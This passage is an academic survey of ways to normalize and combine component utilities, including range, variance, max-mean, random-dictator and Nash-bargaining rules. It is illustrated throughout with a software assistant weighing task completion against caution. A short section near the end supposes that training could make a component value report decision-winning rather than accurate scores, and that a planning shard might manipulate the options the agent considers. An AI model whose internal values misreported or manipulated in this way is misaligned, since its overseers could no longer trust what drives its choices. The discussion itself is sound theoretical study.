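Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, replace the last three axioms with a single one. It requires society to be indifferent between two gambles when two people have opposite, equally strong preferences between them and everyone else is indifferent. Equal gains and losses must then cancel, so the weights must be equal. But the proof measures the strength of a preference on the 0-to-1 scale, so the case for equal ranges depends on that definition. If we measured strength in standard deviations,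 the same argument would support variance normalization. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure is a normative assumption, and that it treats people as if they had equal capacities for wellbeing even if they don't.

### A disaster that weakens caution

Suppose the assistant now recognizes a seventh option, g, which would wreck the system it works on. It scores 0 on finishing and −90 on caution, so it would never be chosen on either value alone. But adding it widens the range of caution from 10 to 100, and r falls from 10 to 1.

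| Option | Total before g (r = 10) | Total after g (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 100 |
| b | 130 | 94 |
| c | 120 | 84 |
| d | 40 | 4 |
| e | 100 | 10 |
| f | 40 | 4 |
| g | | −90 |

Option a now wins, as it did when the assistant added raw scores. On the scaled utilities, b's advantage over a in caution has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.04, while its disadvantage in finishing is still 0.1. Recognizing a disaster has made the assistant less cautious in every choice that doesn't involve the disaster. The assistant switches from b to a when g's caution score falls below −30, and a worse disaster weakens caution further.

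Before g appeared, option a was the worst on caution's scale, and afterwards it is 90% of the way to the best. Hausman acknowledged a similar oddity in people: under the zero-one rule, those who are good at imagining misery come out better off. The rule also limits how much the disaster can count. However terrible g is, the gap between it and caution's best option counts exactly as much as the gap between finishing everything and finishing nothing.

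Arrow raised the general form of this problem as an objection to the zero-one rule. Adding options can change how society ranks the existing ones. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that any normalization that avoids this entirely, and so is independent of irrelevant alternatives, must either let one value dictate or ignore unanimous preferences. The essay raises a more specific worry about the minimum. It is unclear why the worst possible outcome should affect the scale at all, and this may expose a value to extortion by someone who can threaten something worse.

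### Two classes and rare extremes

The main objection to range normalization is that it ignores how the options are distributed between the extremes. Imagine a thousand options. On one theory, half are permissible and score 1, and half are impermissible and score 0. On another, one option scores 1, one scores 0 and the rest score between 0.49 and 0.51. Both theories have a range of 1. Two options picked at random have about an even chance of differing by 1 on the first theory, but they almost never differ by more than 0.02 on the second. The first theory will therefore determine nearly every choice between a permissible and an impermissible option if the agent's credence in it is above about 2%.

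Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors illustrate the problem with a character called Sophie. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% credence in a version of utilitarianism. On the utilitarian theory, value can range only from that of ten billion lives of agony to that of ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying.

If a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, the utilitarian range is 20 billion lives. Saving a family of four gains 4 parts in 20 billion, or 0.0000000002 of the range, while a lie loses the whole absolutist range. Weighted by credence, the loss from lying is 0.01 and the gain is about 0.0000000002, so Sophie must not lie. She would need to save about 200 million people to justify it. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors point out that she shouldn't lie to save the family even if her credence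 in absolutism is only 0.000001%. Bounding and rescaling the utilities was meant to prevent this kind of result.

The same thing can happen inside an agent. A value that amounts to a single rule, such as never deleting a user's files, puts every option in one of two classes, so each violation loses the value's full range. A value with many gradations, such as the quality of the finished work, usually has only a small part of its range at stake. Range normalization then favours the rule because it has only two levels, even if the two values have equal weights.

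The objection also applies to the invariance axiom, under which a value's weight can't depend on where the redundant options fall between its extremes. Anyone who thinks Sophie's absolutism has too much influence because it leaves the middle of its range empty has a reason to reject invariance, and with it the step in the proof that leads to the range.

### Achievable policies

Range normalization has the advantage of needing only the best and worst scores, so an agent doesn't have to decide how probable each option is or how much it should count. Duplicate options don't affect it either, so deleting f, the duplicate of d, leaves both ranges unchanged. This matters because the number of options can depend on how finely we describe them, for instance on whether we count writing a proposal in blue ink and in black ink as two options or one. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* treats sensitivity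 to such details as a serious fault in a normalization and concludes that scaling by range, though the simplest of the methods it compares, has the best formal properties.

Commenters on the essay complained that the rule lets far-fetched possibilities determine behaviour. Armstrong answers that the range should cover the expected results of policies the agent could follow, meaning complete plans for what to do in each situation, not every outcome it can imagine. If the most reckless policy available to the assistant leads to the disaster only one time in ten, and otherwise scores 0 on caution, its expected caution score is −9. The range of caution is then 19, r is about 5.3 and b wins again.

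This can help Sophie too, though how much depends on how her absolutism counts lies. Suppose her best and worst policies differ by a thousand lives in expectation. Saving four people is then worth 0.4% of the utilitarian range. If each lie is a separate wrong and her worst policy would involve ten thousand of them, one lie lowers the absolutist value by a ten-thousandth of its range, and she should clearly lie. But if a single lie makes a whole life as wrong as it can be, one lie lowers that value by the full range. She would then have to save at least eleven people to justify lying, which is far fewer than 200 million but more than the four in her family.

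Measuring the range over achievable policies makes the scale depend on how capable the agent is. The effect can be very large when one value keeps growing with resources and another has diminishing returns. If an agent went from controlling one eight-billionth of the world's resources to all of them, the range of the first value might grow eight billion times and the range of the second only a hundred times. A given gain on the first value would then count 80 million times less, relative to the second, than before.

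One defence is that the range is supposed to measure how much difference the agent can make to a value by serving it instead of working against it, and a more capable agent makes a bigger difference. But the new scale also applies to decisions where the extra capability is of no use. Suppose an upgrade lets the assistant score up to 200 on finishing in some tasks, while the range of caution stays at 10. Then r rises to 20, and e wins whenever r is above 15. When the upgraded assistant next faces the original six options, it picks e and does nothing towards a task that the old version would have mostly finished.

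## What does giving every value the same variance achieve?

Range normalization uses only a value's two extreme options, which is why Sophie's absolutism, with nothing between its extremes, had so much influence. Variance normalization uses the scores of all the options. The variance of a component utility is the average squared distance of its scores from their mean, and the rule divides by the square root of the variance, which is the standard deviation:

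U′(x) = (U(x) − mean of U) / (standard deviation of U)

Subtracting the mean doesn't affect choices, but it turns the scores into z-scores, which have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

In the six-option example, the standard deviation is about 45.4 for finishing and 2.92 for caution, so r is about 15.5. That is just above the threshold of 15, so e scores 155 points to b's 152, and the assistant does nothing towards the task.

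Giving two values the same variance gives them equal influence, if we measure influence by the correlation between each value's utility and the total. When two terms have the same standard deviation and a correlation of ρ with each other, each has a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2) with the total. For finishing and caution, ρ is −0.615, so both correlations are about 0.44, compared with 0.999 and −0.57 for the raw scores. With three or more values, influence can still be unequal, because positively correlated values reinforce each other. If two values have identical scores and a third is uncorrelated with them, the first two each have a correlation of 0.89 with the total and the third has 0.45. Splitting one concern into two near-copies would therefore increase its influence, unless each copy had half the weight.

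### Two other measures of spread

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* introduces two similar rules. One sets the unit to the mean absolute difference, the average gap between the scores of two options. The other uses the mean absolute deviation from the median, the average distance between an option's score and the middle score. The table gives the results for the six options.

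| Normalization | Unit of finishing | Unit of caution | r | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 100 | 10 | 10 | b |
| Variance | 45.4 | 2.92 | 15.5 | e |
| Mean absolute difference | 56.7 | 3.33 | 17 | e |
| Deviation from the median | 45 | 1.67 | 27 | e |

Four of the six options score 4 on caution, so caution has a small spread by any measure that uses every option, and dividing by that spread makes its scaled scores large. The effect is strongest for deviation from the median, because those four options are at the median and add nothing to the spread. The resulting r is 27, and above 25 finishing can only break ties, so caution dominates even though the rule was meant to stop one value from dominating.

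The three measures do better than range in the example of a thousand options, where the two-level theory needed a credence of only about 2% to win under range. If the other theory's middle scores are evenly spaced between 0.49 and 0.51, the required credence rises to about 30% under variance, 54% under mean absolute difference and 63% under deviation from the median. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors think it unclear which of the three handles such cases best. All three also give a utility function and its mirror image the same unit, unlike the rules that Sen and Sepielli mentioned.

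Under all three, a disastrous option still weakens caution. Adding option g, which scores 0 on finishing and −90 on caution, lowers r to about 1.35 under variance normalization, and a wins. Variance is sensitive to a single remote score because it squares the distances. Deviation from the median is less sensitive, so r is about 2.6 and b stays narrowly ahead of a. These figures count all seven options equally, and g would matter less if it had a small probability.

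### Equal distance from indifference

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord choose between the measures by making equal say precise in two ways. Their first argument starts from the fact that a flat utility function, which gives every option the same score, has no effect on decisions, and a nearly flat one has very little. They therefore measure how much say a theory has by the distance between its scaled utility function and the nearest flat one.

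With two options, we can plot a utility function as a point whose coordinates are its two scores. Flat functions, which score both options equally, form a diagonal line. The shortest path from a point to this line meets it at a right angle, where both coordinates equal the mean of the two scores. From (4, 1), the path leads to (2.5, 2.5), a distance of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.12. From (−4, 1), it leads to (−1.5, −1.5), a distance of about 3.54. Dividing each function by its distance from the line puts both one unit away, which gives them equal influence on the sum.

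The same reasoning works for any finite number of options. The nearest flat function gives every option the mean score, and the distance to it is the square root of the sum of the squared deviations from the mean. The paper defines variance as this sum of squares, so it calls the distance the standard deviation. Variance is usually defined as the average of the squares instead, which makes the distance for n options √n times the standard deviation. For (4, 1), the standard deviation is then 1.5 and the distance is 1.5√2. The choice of definition doesn't affect r when all the utilities cover the same options, because √n cancels out.

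Other ways of measuring distance lead to other rules. If we add up the absolute differences between two functions, the nearest flat function takes the median value, and equal distance means equal deviation from the median. If we use only the largest difference, equal distance means equal range. These two measures are the ends of a family in which we raise each difference to a power p, add up the results and take the p-th root. Variance corresponds to p = 2. The choice of p can change what the assistant does. With p = 3, for example, r is about 13.1 and b wins.

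The paper's own explanation of how much say a theory has counts against using the range. It suggests that a theory which moves one option away from a flat score gains more say by moving a second option as well. With four options, moving from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0, 0) increases the Euclidean distance to the nearest flat function, but if distance is measured by the largest difference on any one option, it stays at 1/2.

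One argument in the paper for p = 2 is that Euclidean distance treats every direction in the space alike, so rotating the space doesn't change distances. Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015) proved a related result in *Geometry on the Utility Space*. They considered the space of all possible preferences over gambles on a fixed set of options, and asked which measures of distance between preferences respect its structure. One way to represent this space is to scale every utility function to a mean of zero and a fixed sum of squares, which puts the functions on a sphere. Another is to fix the lowest score at −1 and the highest at 1, which puts them on parts of the surface of a cube. They proved that only the geometry of the sphere fits the space, provided that the options are interchangeable before anyone's preferences are considered.

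The theorem covers only Riemannian metrics, which are smooth and look Euclidean at short distances, so it doesn't compare Euclidean distance with the alternatives that lead to range or the median. Durand and colleagues also restrict it to options with no natural structure, which excludes amounts of money. Treating all directions alike isn't obviously a virtue here, because the axes of the space stand for the options an agent chooses between. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors accept that this first argument alone does not establish variance normalization.

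### An equal chance of changing the decision

Their second argument uses the idea of voting power, which is the probability that one person's vote decides an election when every way for the others to vote is equally likely. Each voter has one vote, but theories differ in credence, so they give each theory the same tiny amount of extra credence, p, and consider how much difference it makes.

Suppose the agent's total before the addition puts option B ahead of option A, while the theory prefers A by t on its scaled utility function. The slice puts A ahead only if B's lead is smaller than p·t/(1 − p), which is almost exactly p·t when p is tiny. If p = 0.001, B's lead must be below about 0.002 when t = 2, or about 0.004 when t = 4. Leads this small are all about equally likely, so doubling t doubles the chance that the slice reverses the order. The probability that the slice affects a choice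 among three or more options is of order p², so we can ignore those cases in the limit.

If all pairs of options are equally likely to be in close contention, a theory's chance of changing the decision is proportional to the sum of the gaps between its values for the two options in each pair. Every theory therefore has the same chance only if the mean absolute difference between options is the same for every theory.

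A theory has more at stake in some decisions than in others. In the paper's example, utilitarianism has far more at stake in deciding whether a million people die than in deciding about a pinprick. To account for this, we multiply the chance of reversing the choice between two options by the gain from reversing it. If the theory's values for the options differ by t, the chance is proportional to t and the gain is t, so the expected gain is proportional to t². The average of t² over pairs drawn at random, with repeats allowed, is exactly twice the variance, so giving every theory the same expected gain requires giving them all the same variance.

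The argument is supposed to provide a common scale, but comparing gains across theories already requires one. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors respond by requiring that the normalization used to make decisions also be used to measure the gains. If we instead measured gains as fractions of each value's range and still asked for equal expected gains, the unit for decisions would have to be the variance divided by the range. In the six-option example, r would then be about 24 instead of 15.5. The argument shows that variance normalization is the only rule that is fair by its own measure of gain, and someone who preferred another measure would reach another rule.

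They prefer variance partly because it is the only rule that both arguments can support. Each argument can also support other rules, though. The first supports variance only if we choose Euclidean distance, and the second only if we measure gains in the rule's own units.

### What the agent would have to be ignorant of

The voting-power proof depends on three assumptions of ignorance, plus some technical conditions that keep the probabilities smooth and the averages finite. The assumptions of ignorance fit better when we know nothing about the rest of the agent's values than when we can list them.

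One assumption is that the uncertainty about the agent's total treats all options alike, so that relabelling them wouldn't change any probabilities. In the assistant's case, 12 of the 15 pairs of options include c, d or f, none of which can beat b, so most of the measured spread comes from comparisons that can't affect the choice. If we compute the standard deviations from a, b and e alone, r is about 10.9 and b wins.

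In the 2017 post *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, Armstrong mentions a possible requirement that removing such inferior options should not change the normalization. Range normalization can also fail this requirement, since the disaster g is one of those options. The post assumes a similar symmetry between options. A commenter objects that real strategies have internal structure. Many are plans with separate parts for different observations, and swapping whole plans at random would not preserve those parts.

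An agent's values may also be correlated. Options that score well on caution tend to score badly on finishing, so the more cautious of two options usually scores much lower on finishing. Close contests are therefore rarer than the proof assumes among the pairs of options that differ most on caution.

A further assumption is that almost every possible set of totals has a positive probability density, so any two options could be nearly tied. But for an agent with two known values and fixed weights, the totals are certain. At r = 5, b leads a by 10 points, and a small enough increase in the weight of either value can't change the choice. The assumption makes more sense for a designer who must pick a rule before knowing what tasks the agent will face or what values it will learn.

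The proof also assumes that each option is available independently of the others. But options are often available or unavailable together. An assistant that can overwrite a file can usually also save a copy first, and one without access to the file can do neither.

### A duplicate that changes the choice

Options d and f are identical ways of idling, and the assistant never chooses either, but deleting f changes the assistant's choice. The standard deviation of finishing falls slightly, from 45.4 to 44.5, while that of caution rises from 2.92 to 3.2. This lowers r from 15.5 to 13.9, below the threshold of 15, so b wins by about 146 points to 139. The assistant now does most of a task that it ignored when f was on the list.

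This happens because f is at the bottom on finishing but close to the average on caution. Each extra copy adds a low finishing score and a caution score near the middle, which makes caution's spread smaller relative to finishing's. As copies are added, r approaches about 21.7. Without d or f, r would be about 11.1. Anyone who controls how finely the list divides up idling therefore partly controls how cautious the assistant is.

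Mean absolute difference has the same fault. Removing f lowers r from 17 to 14.5, which again changes the choice from e to b. Under deviation from the median, removing f lowers r from 27 to 19, but the choice remains e. Under range normalization, r is 10 with or without f.

Armstrong's later essay, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, applies this test and several others to five normalizations. Two of the normalizations scale by the distance from the mean to the best or worst option, as Sepielli and Sen suggested.

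| Property | Range | Mean to best | Worst to mean | Mean difference | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A utility and its negative get the same unit | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Removing a duplicate changes nothing | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Irrelevant distinctions change nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The total varies continuously with the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
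| Independent of irrelevant alternatives | No | No | No | No | No |
| Never rewards lying | No | No | No | No | No |

The third row concerns agents that choose policies. Suppose the assistant will receive one of two tasks with equal probability. Its options differ only on finishing in one task and only on caution in the other, with a standard deviation of 10 in each case. A policy specifies an action for each task. Across randomly chosen policies, the expected score on each value has a standard deviation of 5, so r is 1.

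Now suppose the assistant sees a distant star during the second task, and its light is equally likely to be slightly redder or slightly bluer. The colour affects neither value, but a policy can now specify a different action for each colour. A random policy picks the two actions independently, and the average of two independent picks varies less than a single pick. The standard deviation of caution falls from 5 to about 3.5, so r rises to 1.4. With a hundred equally likely shades, r would be 10, and an irrelevant detail would give caution ten times as much influence. The range stays the same, because the best policy picks the best action for every shade and the worst policy picks the worst.

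The 2017 post splits this test into a weak version and a strong one. In the weak version, the irrelevant distinction is the only thing the agent might observe at that point. In the strong version, it might also observe something relevant, such as which of the two tasks has arrived. Variance normalization passes the weak version because averaging over the colours reduces every value's variance by the same factor, which leaves r unchanged. It fails the strong version, as the star example shows. Mean absolute difference fails both because averaging also changes the shape of a distribution, which can affect the mean difference more for some values than for others. Range passes both, as do the two rules that use the mean and one extreme.

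Armstrong points out that, because of this failure, an agent can't ignore the parts of the world that don't affect any of its values. A defender of variance normalization can reply that these examples give every option or policy equal weight, and that duplicates should share the probability of a single option. Variance normalization then needs a way to decide which options are duplicates, whereas range normalization doesn't.

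A commenter on the 2018 essay defends using variance because an agent usually can't list every policy it could follow, but can estimate a variance from a random sample. Sampling helps less when a few rare options account for most of the spread. In the example of a thousand options, a sample of 50 has about a 90% chance of missing both extremes of the theory that puts nearly every option close to the middle. The agent would then estimate the standard deviation at about 0.006 instead of 0.023, which would make that theory about four times as influential.

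### Which rules reward exaggeration?

The last row of the table matters most when different people supply the scores. For example, one person might supply the finishing scores and another the caution scores, each wanting only what is best for their own value. If the assistant adds the raw scores, either person can gain influence by multiplying all their scores by ten.

Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, showed how general this incentive is. In their model, each person privately knows how much every option is worth to them, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the group chooses the option with the highest weighted sum of reported scores. Unless one person has all the weight, at least one person has a positive weight of no more than half, and that person does better on average by reporting 0 for their worst option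 and 1 for their best, whatever their true values. The proof holds for any number of people and options and for any correlation between people's preferences, provided every combination of preferences is possible.

Range normalization removes this incentive because it moves everyone's worst and best options to 0 and 1, but people can still exaggerate the values of the options in between. Kikuchi and Koriyama describe an earlier result by Börgers and Postl about two people who rank three options in opposite orders, where only the value of the middle option is uncertain. Even then, any weighted sum that doesn't make one person a dictator gives someone a reason to misreport.

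In the seven-option version of the assistant's choice, which includes the disaster g, range normalization selects option a if the scores are honest. But the person responsible for caution could report that a is as bad as g, scoring both at −90. The range is still 100, so the exaggeration carries no penalty. Option a's total falls from 100 to 10, and b wins with 94. On caution's true scores, b is 4 points better than a.

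Variance normalization discourages exaggeration because extreme scores increase a value's standard deviation, which reduces its influence everywhere else. The voting-power argument shows when this makes honest reporting the best policy. Let u be the true utility function and v the reported one. If v gets a small weight, the chance that it reverses the order of two options is proportional to the reported gap between them, and the gain from a reversal is the true gap. Summed over all pairs, the expected gain is proportional to the covariance between u and v.

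Covariance is the product of the two standard deviations and the correlation. Variance normalization fixes the standard deviation of the report, so only a higher correlation can increase the expected gain. An honest report already has a correlation of 1 and can't be improved. Range normalization instead lets each reported score lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the report that maximizes covariance gives 1 to every option above the true mean and 0 to every option below it.

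In the original six-option example, caution's two-level report gives 1 to option e and 0 to the other five. Compared with honest reporting, this raises the expected gain by about 10% under range normalization or mean absolute difference normalization, but lowers it by about 13% under variance normalization.

Reporting scores honestly is the best strategy under variance normalization only if the people supplying them agree with the rule about which options are likely to matter. Armstrong's 2018 essay credits Cotton-Barratt with showing that the method resists lying when a utility function's advocate doesn't know the other utilities. An advocate who does know them can misreport scores to put the spread where it is useful. In the seven-option case, the person responsible for caution can see that the assistant will never choose g, which would be a disaster. Reporting g as 4, no worse than idling,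 instead of −90 shrinks caution's standard deviation from 33.1 to 2.7. This raises r from 1.35 to about 16.5, and e, caution's favourite option, wins.

The covariance argument also assumes that each person has only a small share of the total weight. *Preference Intensity Representation* finds that, in large elections, two rules that add up voters' scores for candidates are strategically equivalent if they offer the same extreme ballots, but this doesn't hold in small elections. The assistant's two values are like an electorate of two. With six options and range normalization, the two-level report for finishing would give 1 to a, b and c. Options b and c would then tie for first, whereas honest scores would have ensured that the better of the two won.

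No weighted sum can remove every incentive to lie. *Strategy-Proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2007) gives a new proof of Hylland's theorem, which states that only one kind of rule never rewards misreporting and also satisfies a weak requirement to respect unanimity. That kind of rule picks one person at random, with fixed probabilities, and does what that person wants. For the assistant with equal weights, such a rule tosses a coin between a and e, which gives expected scores of 50 on finishing and 5 on caution. A gamble with a 5/6 chance of b and a 1/6 chance of e would keep the expected score on caution at 5 and raise the one on finishing to 75.

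Repeated decisions can partly solve this problem. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite a result by Jackson and Sonnenschein that a group can come close to an efficient rule by linking many independent copies of the same decision. Roughly, if people may report a strong preference only as often as strong preferences are expected to occur, they have a reason to save those reports for decisions where they do have a strong preference.

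### When a component value could misreport

Misreporting is impossible in the simplest kind of agent, where each component utility is a fixed function whose scores don't depend on how the agent will add them up. Armstrong's 2017 post makes the related point that an agent unsure of its own utility function doesn't need to worry about extortion, because its only opponent is itself. For such an agent, failing to reward honesty is not a reason to reject a normalization.

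The problem returns if something adjusts the scores according to the decisions they produce. The clearest case is when several teams write reward functions for one agent, because a team that sees its concern keep losing can change its numbers. Training could also cause the problem without anyone intending it. If a training process adjusted the part of an agent that computes caution whenever the final decision was not cautious enough, it would favour scores that win decisions over scores that accurately reflect how cautious each option is. With range normalization, this pressure would tend to push scores towards two levels, while with variance normalization it would tend to flatten the differences between options that never come close to winning.

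Shard theory also suggests that a large shard, if it can plan, might influence which options the agent considers or what the agent expects to happen. It could then manipulate a normalization that depends on the list of options, even if every score were accurate. Under variance normalization, for example, getting the agent to think of more ways to idle would increase caution's influence.

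## Can a shared reference point set the scale?

Range and variance normalization both measure how a value's scores spread across the options. Reference-point normalization instead sets the distance between two chosen points, such as a value's best outcome and a default, to be the same for every value. Armstrong's *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019) gives many of these rules a common interpretation. A value's unit is the amount of utility that an agent with only that value would give up elsewhere to move from some starting point to full control of the decision. In range normalization, the starting point is control by an enemy who wants the worst for the value.

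Milder starting points include the average option, the choice of a "random dictator" that picks one of the agent's values at random and follows it, and a default such as idling. The table shows what each implies for the software assistant. The assistant chooses a when r is below 2.5, b when r is between 2.5 and 15, and e when r is above 15. The last two columns give r after we add the disaster g or delete f, the duplicate way of idling.

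| Starting point | Unit of finishing | Unit of caution | r | r with g | r without f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst option | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Average option | 55 | 5.67 | 9.7 | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| Random dictator | 50 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Idling | 100 | 6 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

In every row, we assume that getting from the starting point to the best option counts equally for each value. We can't test this assumption with the imagined sacrifice, because we measure the sacrifice in each value's own points.

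### The best option against a random one

Armstrong compares several rules in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* and finds max-mean normalization the most appealing. This rule, which Sepielli mentioned, uses the difference between the average option's score and the best option's score as its unit. We can read this unit as the value to an agent of learning its own utility function. An agent that had no idea what its function was could do no better than choose at random, which would give it the average score. If it learned the function, it could choose the best option. It would gain 55 points if the function is finishing and 5.67 if it is caution.

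Mean-min normalization, the rule equivalent to Sen's, measures from the worst option to the average. Armstrong sees no comparable meaning in the gap between complete disaster and a random choice. With the disaster g, r falls to 3.2 under max-mean and b stays narrowly ahead of a, but under mean-min r falls to about 0.5 and a wins.

The main objection to max-mean is its bias between mirror-image values, seen in the five-option example. A value with one rare disaster gets a larger multiplier than its opposite, which has one rare jackpot. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* finds no reason to treat rare bad outcomes differently from rare good ones. Armstrong would reply that the best option has a special role, since an agent's job is to move the outcome from random to best. That explains why max-mean treats the best and worst options differently,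 but not why a value that random choices nearly satisfy should get the larger multiplier.

Choosing at random can also mean different things. Armstrong's *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019) raises the question of whether a random policy picks among outcomes or among the agent's possible outputs. If the assistant typed random characters, it would almost always produce gibberish and accomplish nothing, so its average result would be close to idling. That would make r about 16.7 instead of 9.7, and e would win. The essay adds that it's unclear how to count an option that leads to twenty further choices, and that a random policy includes options the agent would never choose under any of its values.

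### Obeying a value picked at random

Armstrong's essay replaces the random policy with the random dictator, which picks each value with a probability equal to its weight. With equal weights, this is the coin toss between a and e, which averages 50 on finishing and 5 on caution. Each average is halfway between that value's best and worst scores, so r is 10, as it is under range normalization.

Duplicates of d no longer matter, because the dictator never chooses d. A second copy of a or e wouldn't matter either, since the dictator's expected scores would be the same whichever copy it chose. The disaster g has no effect because neither value would pick it.

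The dictator only sets the scale, and the agent still chooses by adding. In an example from the discussion of the essay, each of n values has its own favourite option worth 1, all of them share a second choice worth 1/2, and every other option is worth 0. The dictator never picks the shared second choice, but all the values get the same unit. The sum therefore gives the second choice n/2 points and each favourite 1, so the second choice wins when there are more than two values.

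The unit is zero if a value gets its best outcome whichever value the dictator obeys. Suppose the assistant also has a rule against deleting files, which scores g at 0 and the other six options at 1. The dictator never picks g, so the rule always gets its best outcome, and we would have to divide by zero. Armstrong suggests giving such a value absolute priority and letting the others choose among the options it likes best. He considers this fairly harmless because those options include every other value's favourite. Here, the priority excludes only g. But if the rule scored b at 0.99, the assistant would have to reject b over a loss of 0.01, however little weight the rule had.

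Another difficulty is that the rule against deleting files has six equally good favourites. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, note that the random dictator is well defined only if, whenever a theory has tied favourites, all the other theories are indifferent between them too. With three equally weighted values, r is 5 if a is used as the rule's favourite and 20 if e is used. The assistant chooses b in the first case and e in the second. Breaking the tie at random among the six options would make the duplicate f matter again.

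When the weights are unequal, this scaling counts them twice. If finishing has a weight of 3/4 and caution 1/4, the dictator chooses option a 75% of the time. On average, finishing is then 25 points short of its best score and caution is 7.5 points short. Dividing each value's scores by its average shortfall gives finishing three times the influence of caution, relative to their ranges. Multiplying by the weights triples this ratio, so finishing has nine times the influence. A point of caution is then worth 1.1 points of finishing, and the agent chooses a. Under range normalization with the same weights, a point of caution would be worth 3.3 points of finishing, and the agent would choose b.

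A majority of similar values gets the same double advantage. If nine of ten equally weighted values rank the same option highest, the dictator picks it 90% of the time, which gives each of the nine a smaller unit than the tenth. Armstrong is unsure how serious the double counting is. He says the obvious corrections can make the total jump when the weights or scores change slightly.

### A dollar, an hour or a shared case

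In a comment on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed giving $1 the same value under every theory, so that far-fetched extremes would not set the scale. For the assistant, the shared good could be an hour of work. If an extra hour could add either 10 points of finishing or 1 point of caution, r would be 10.

Armstrong replied that the value of a dollar depends only on a utility function's local properties, so two very similar functions can get very different weights. For example, when a task is nearly done, an extra hour might add only 2 points of finishing. The unit of finishing and r would both fall to 2, and a would win. Finishing would count for more just because further work had become less productive.

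Christiano answered that most real decisions concern local changes, so a local measure is a reasonable basis for them. He added that diminishing returns connect the local value of money to its wider value, especially if the agent can gamble. When each further dollar is worth no more than the one before, a thousand extra dollars are worth at most a thousand times the next one. If the curve of value against money gets steeper over some stretch, the agent can gamble across that stretch so that its expected value rises in a straight line. This puts an upper limit on what a value could gain from more money, but it doesn't show how close the gain would be to that limit.

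The proposal works badly for a value that barely depends on the shared good. If an extra hour added only 0.01 points of caution, r would be 1,000 and caution would dominate. Christiano suggested using a broad basket of resources, such as a small share of everything the agent owns. He also thought that a large weight was less worrying for a theory with nothing to gain from resources, because it would hopefully not require any. This is somewhat reassuring when the agent is dividing a budget, but an absolute ban on lying requires no money and can still determine what the agent says.

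Christiano later noticed another problem, which arises if spending changes the units. Suppose an agent divides $100 between two values with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the utility of each is the logarithm of the dollars it receives. When a value has x dollars, one more adds about 1/x to its utility. If the agent starts from an even split, the units are equal and the best division is $60 and $40. Recalculating the units at that division gives 1/60 and 1/40, which makes the first value's multiplier larger. The best division is now in the ratio 0.6 × 60 to 0.4 × 40, or about $69 and $31. Each recalculation multiplies the ratio by 1.5, so after ten rounds the second value receives less than $2. Fixing the units once would prevent this, but the result would depend on when the agent fixed them.

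We could set the scale with a particular case on which the values agree, instead of with a good. But the result can depend heavily on which case we pick, as it did with average and total utilitarianism, even when the theories are much simpler. Suppose an agent is equally unsure whether a human life matters as much as a chicken's or a million times as much. If we set a human life at 1 on both views, a chicken's life is worth about 0.5 on average, so a human life matters about twice as much. If we set a chicken's life at 1 instead, a human life is worth about 500,000 on average.

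Sepielli proposed comparing moral theories through the options they rank in common. He gave up the proposal because, as MacAskill pointed out, two theories may have several such sets of options, which can imply inconsistent exchange rates. Component values face the same problem. A crash and a corrupted file might both be bad for finishing and for caution. If a crash reduces finishing by 20 points and caution by 2, treating the two losses as equal makes r 10. If a corrupted file reduces them by 5 and 4, the same method makes r 1.25. Both outcomes are bad on both values, but the values' preferences don't determine which pair of losses, if either, is equal.

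### Scaling by the gains from a bargain

Christiano also considered setting each value's unit to the gap between its best outcome and the outcome the agent chooses. He withdrew the idea after noticing that it gives a value more weight the better it is already doing. If the unit is instead the gap between a fallback outcome and the chosen one, a value gets less weight as its gain over the fallback grows. The bargaining solution John Nash proposed in 1950 implicitly scales values this way.

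A bargaining problem has a set of possible outcomes and a fallback, which is what happens if the parties don't agree. Here the parties are the agent's values, and a value's gain is how much an outcome raises its expected utility above the fallback. The Nash solution is the outcome with the largest product of gains, among those that leave no value below the fallback. To include weights, we raise each gain to the power of its weight before multiplying. Multiplying one value's utility by ten multiplies every product by the same number, so the units don't affect the choice. Adding a constant to a utility doesn't affect it either, as long as we add it to the fallback too. However, moving the fallback can change the choice, so we have to decide where to put the zero instead of how large to make the unit.

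Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, shows that the Nash solution also maximizes a weighted sum. Suppose the agent can choose lotteries and at least one outcome gives every value a positive gain. Let A be the Nash solution. We divide each value's gains by its gain under A, so that A gives every value a gain of 1. We also suppose the weights add up to 1, so A's weighted sum is 1.

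Now suppose that another outcome B had a weighted sum of 1 + ε, where ε is positive, and gave value i a scaled gain of xᵢ. Consider a lottery with a tiny probability p of B and otherwise A. It gives value i a gain of 1 + p(xᵢ − 1). The logarithm of a number close to 1 is almost exactly its distance from 1, so the weighted sum of the logarithms of these gains is approximately

w₁·p(x₁ − 1) + w₂·p(x₂ − 1) + … = p·ε

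This is positive for small enough p. Under A, every gain is 1, so the logarithms add up to 0. The lottery would therefore have a larger weighted product of gains than A, which contradicts the definition of A. So no outcome has a scaled sum above 1, and A maximizes the sum.

A also maximizes the smallest scaled gain, since an outcome that gave every value more than 1 would have a sum above 1. Garrabrant proves the converse in replies to comments. Suppose that, on some scale, an outcome gives every value a gain of 1 and maximizes the weighted sum. The average logarithm of any outcome's gains is at most the logarithm of their average, which is at most log 1, or 0. The outcome with gains of 1 reaches this limit, so it has the largest product and is the Nash solution.

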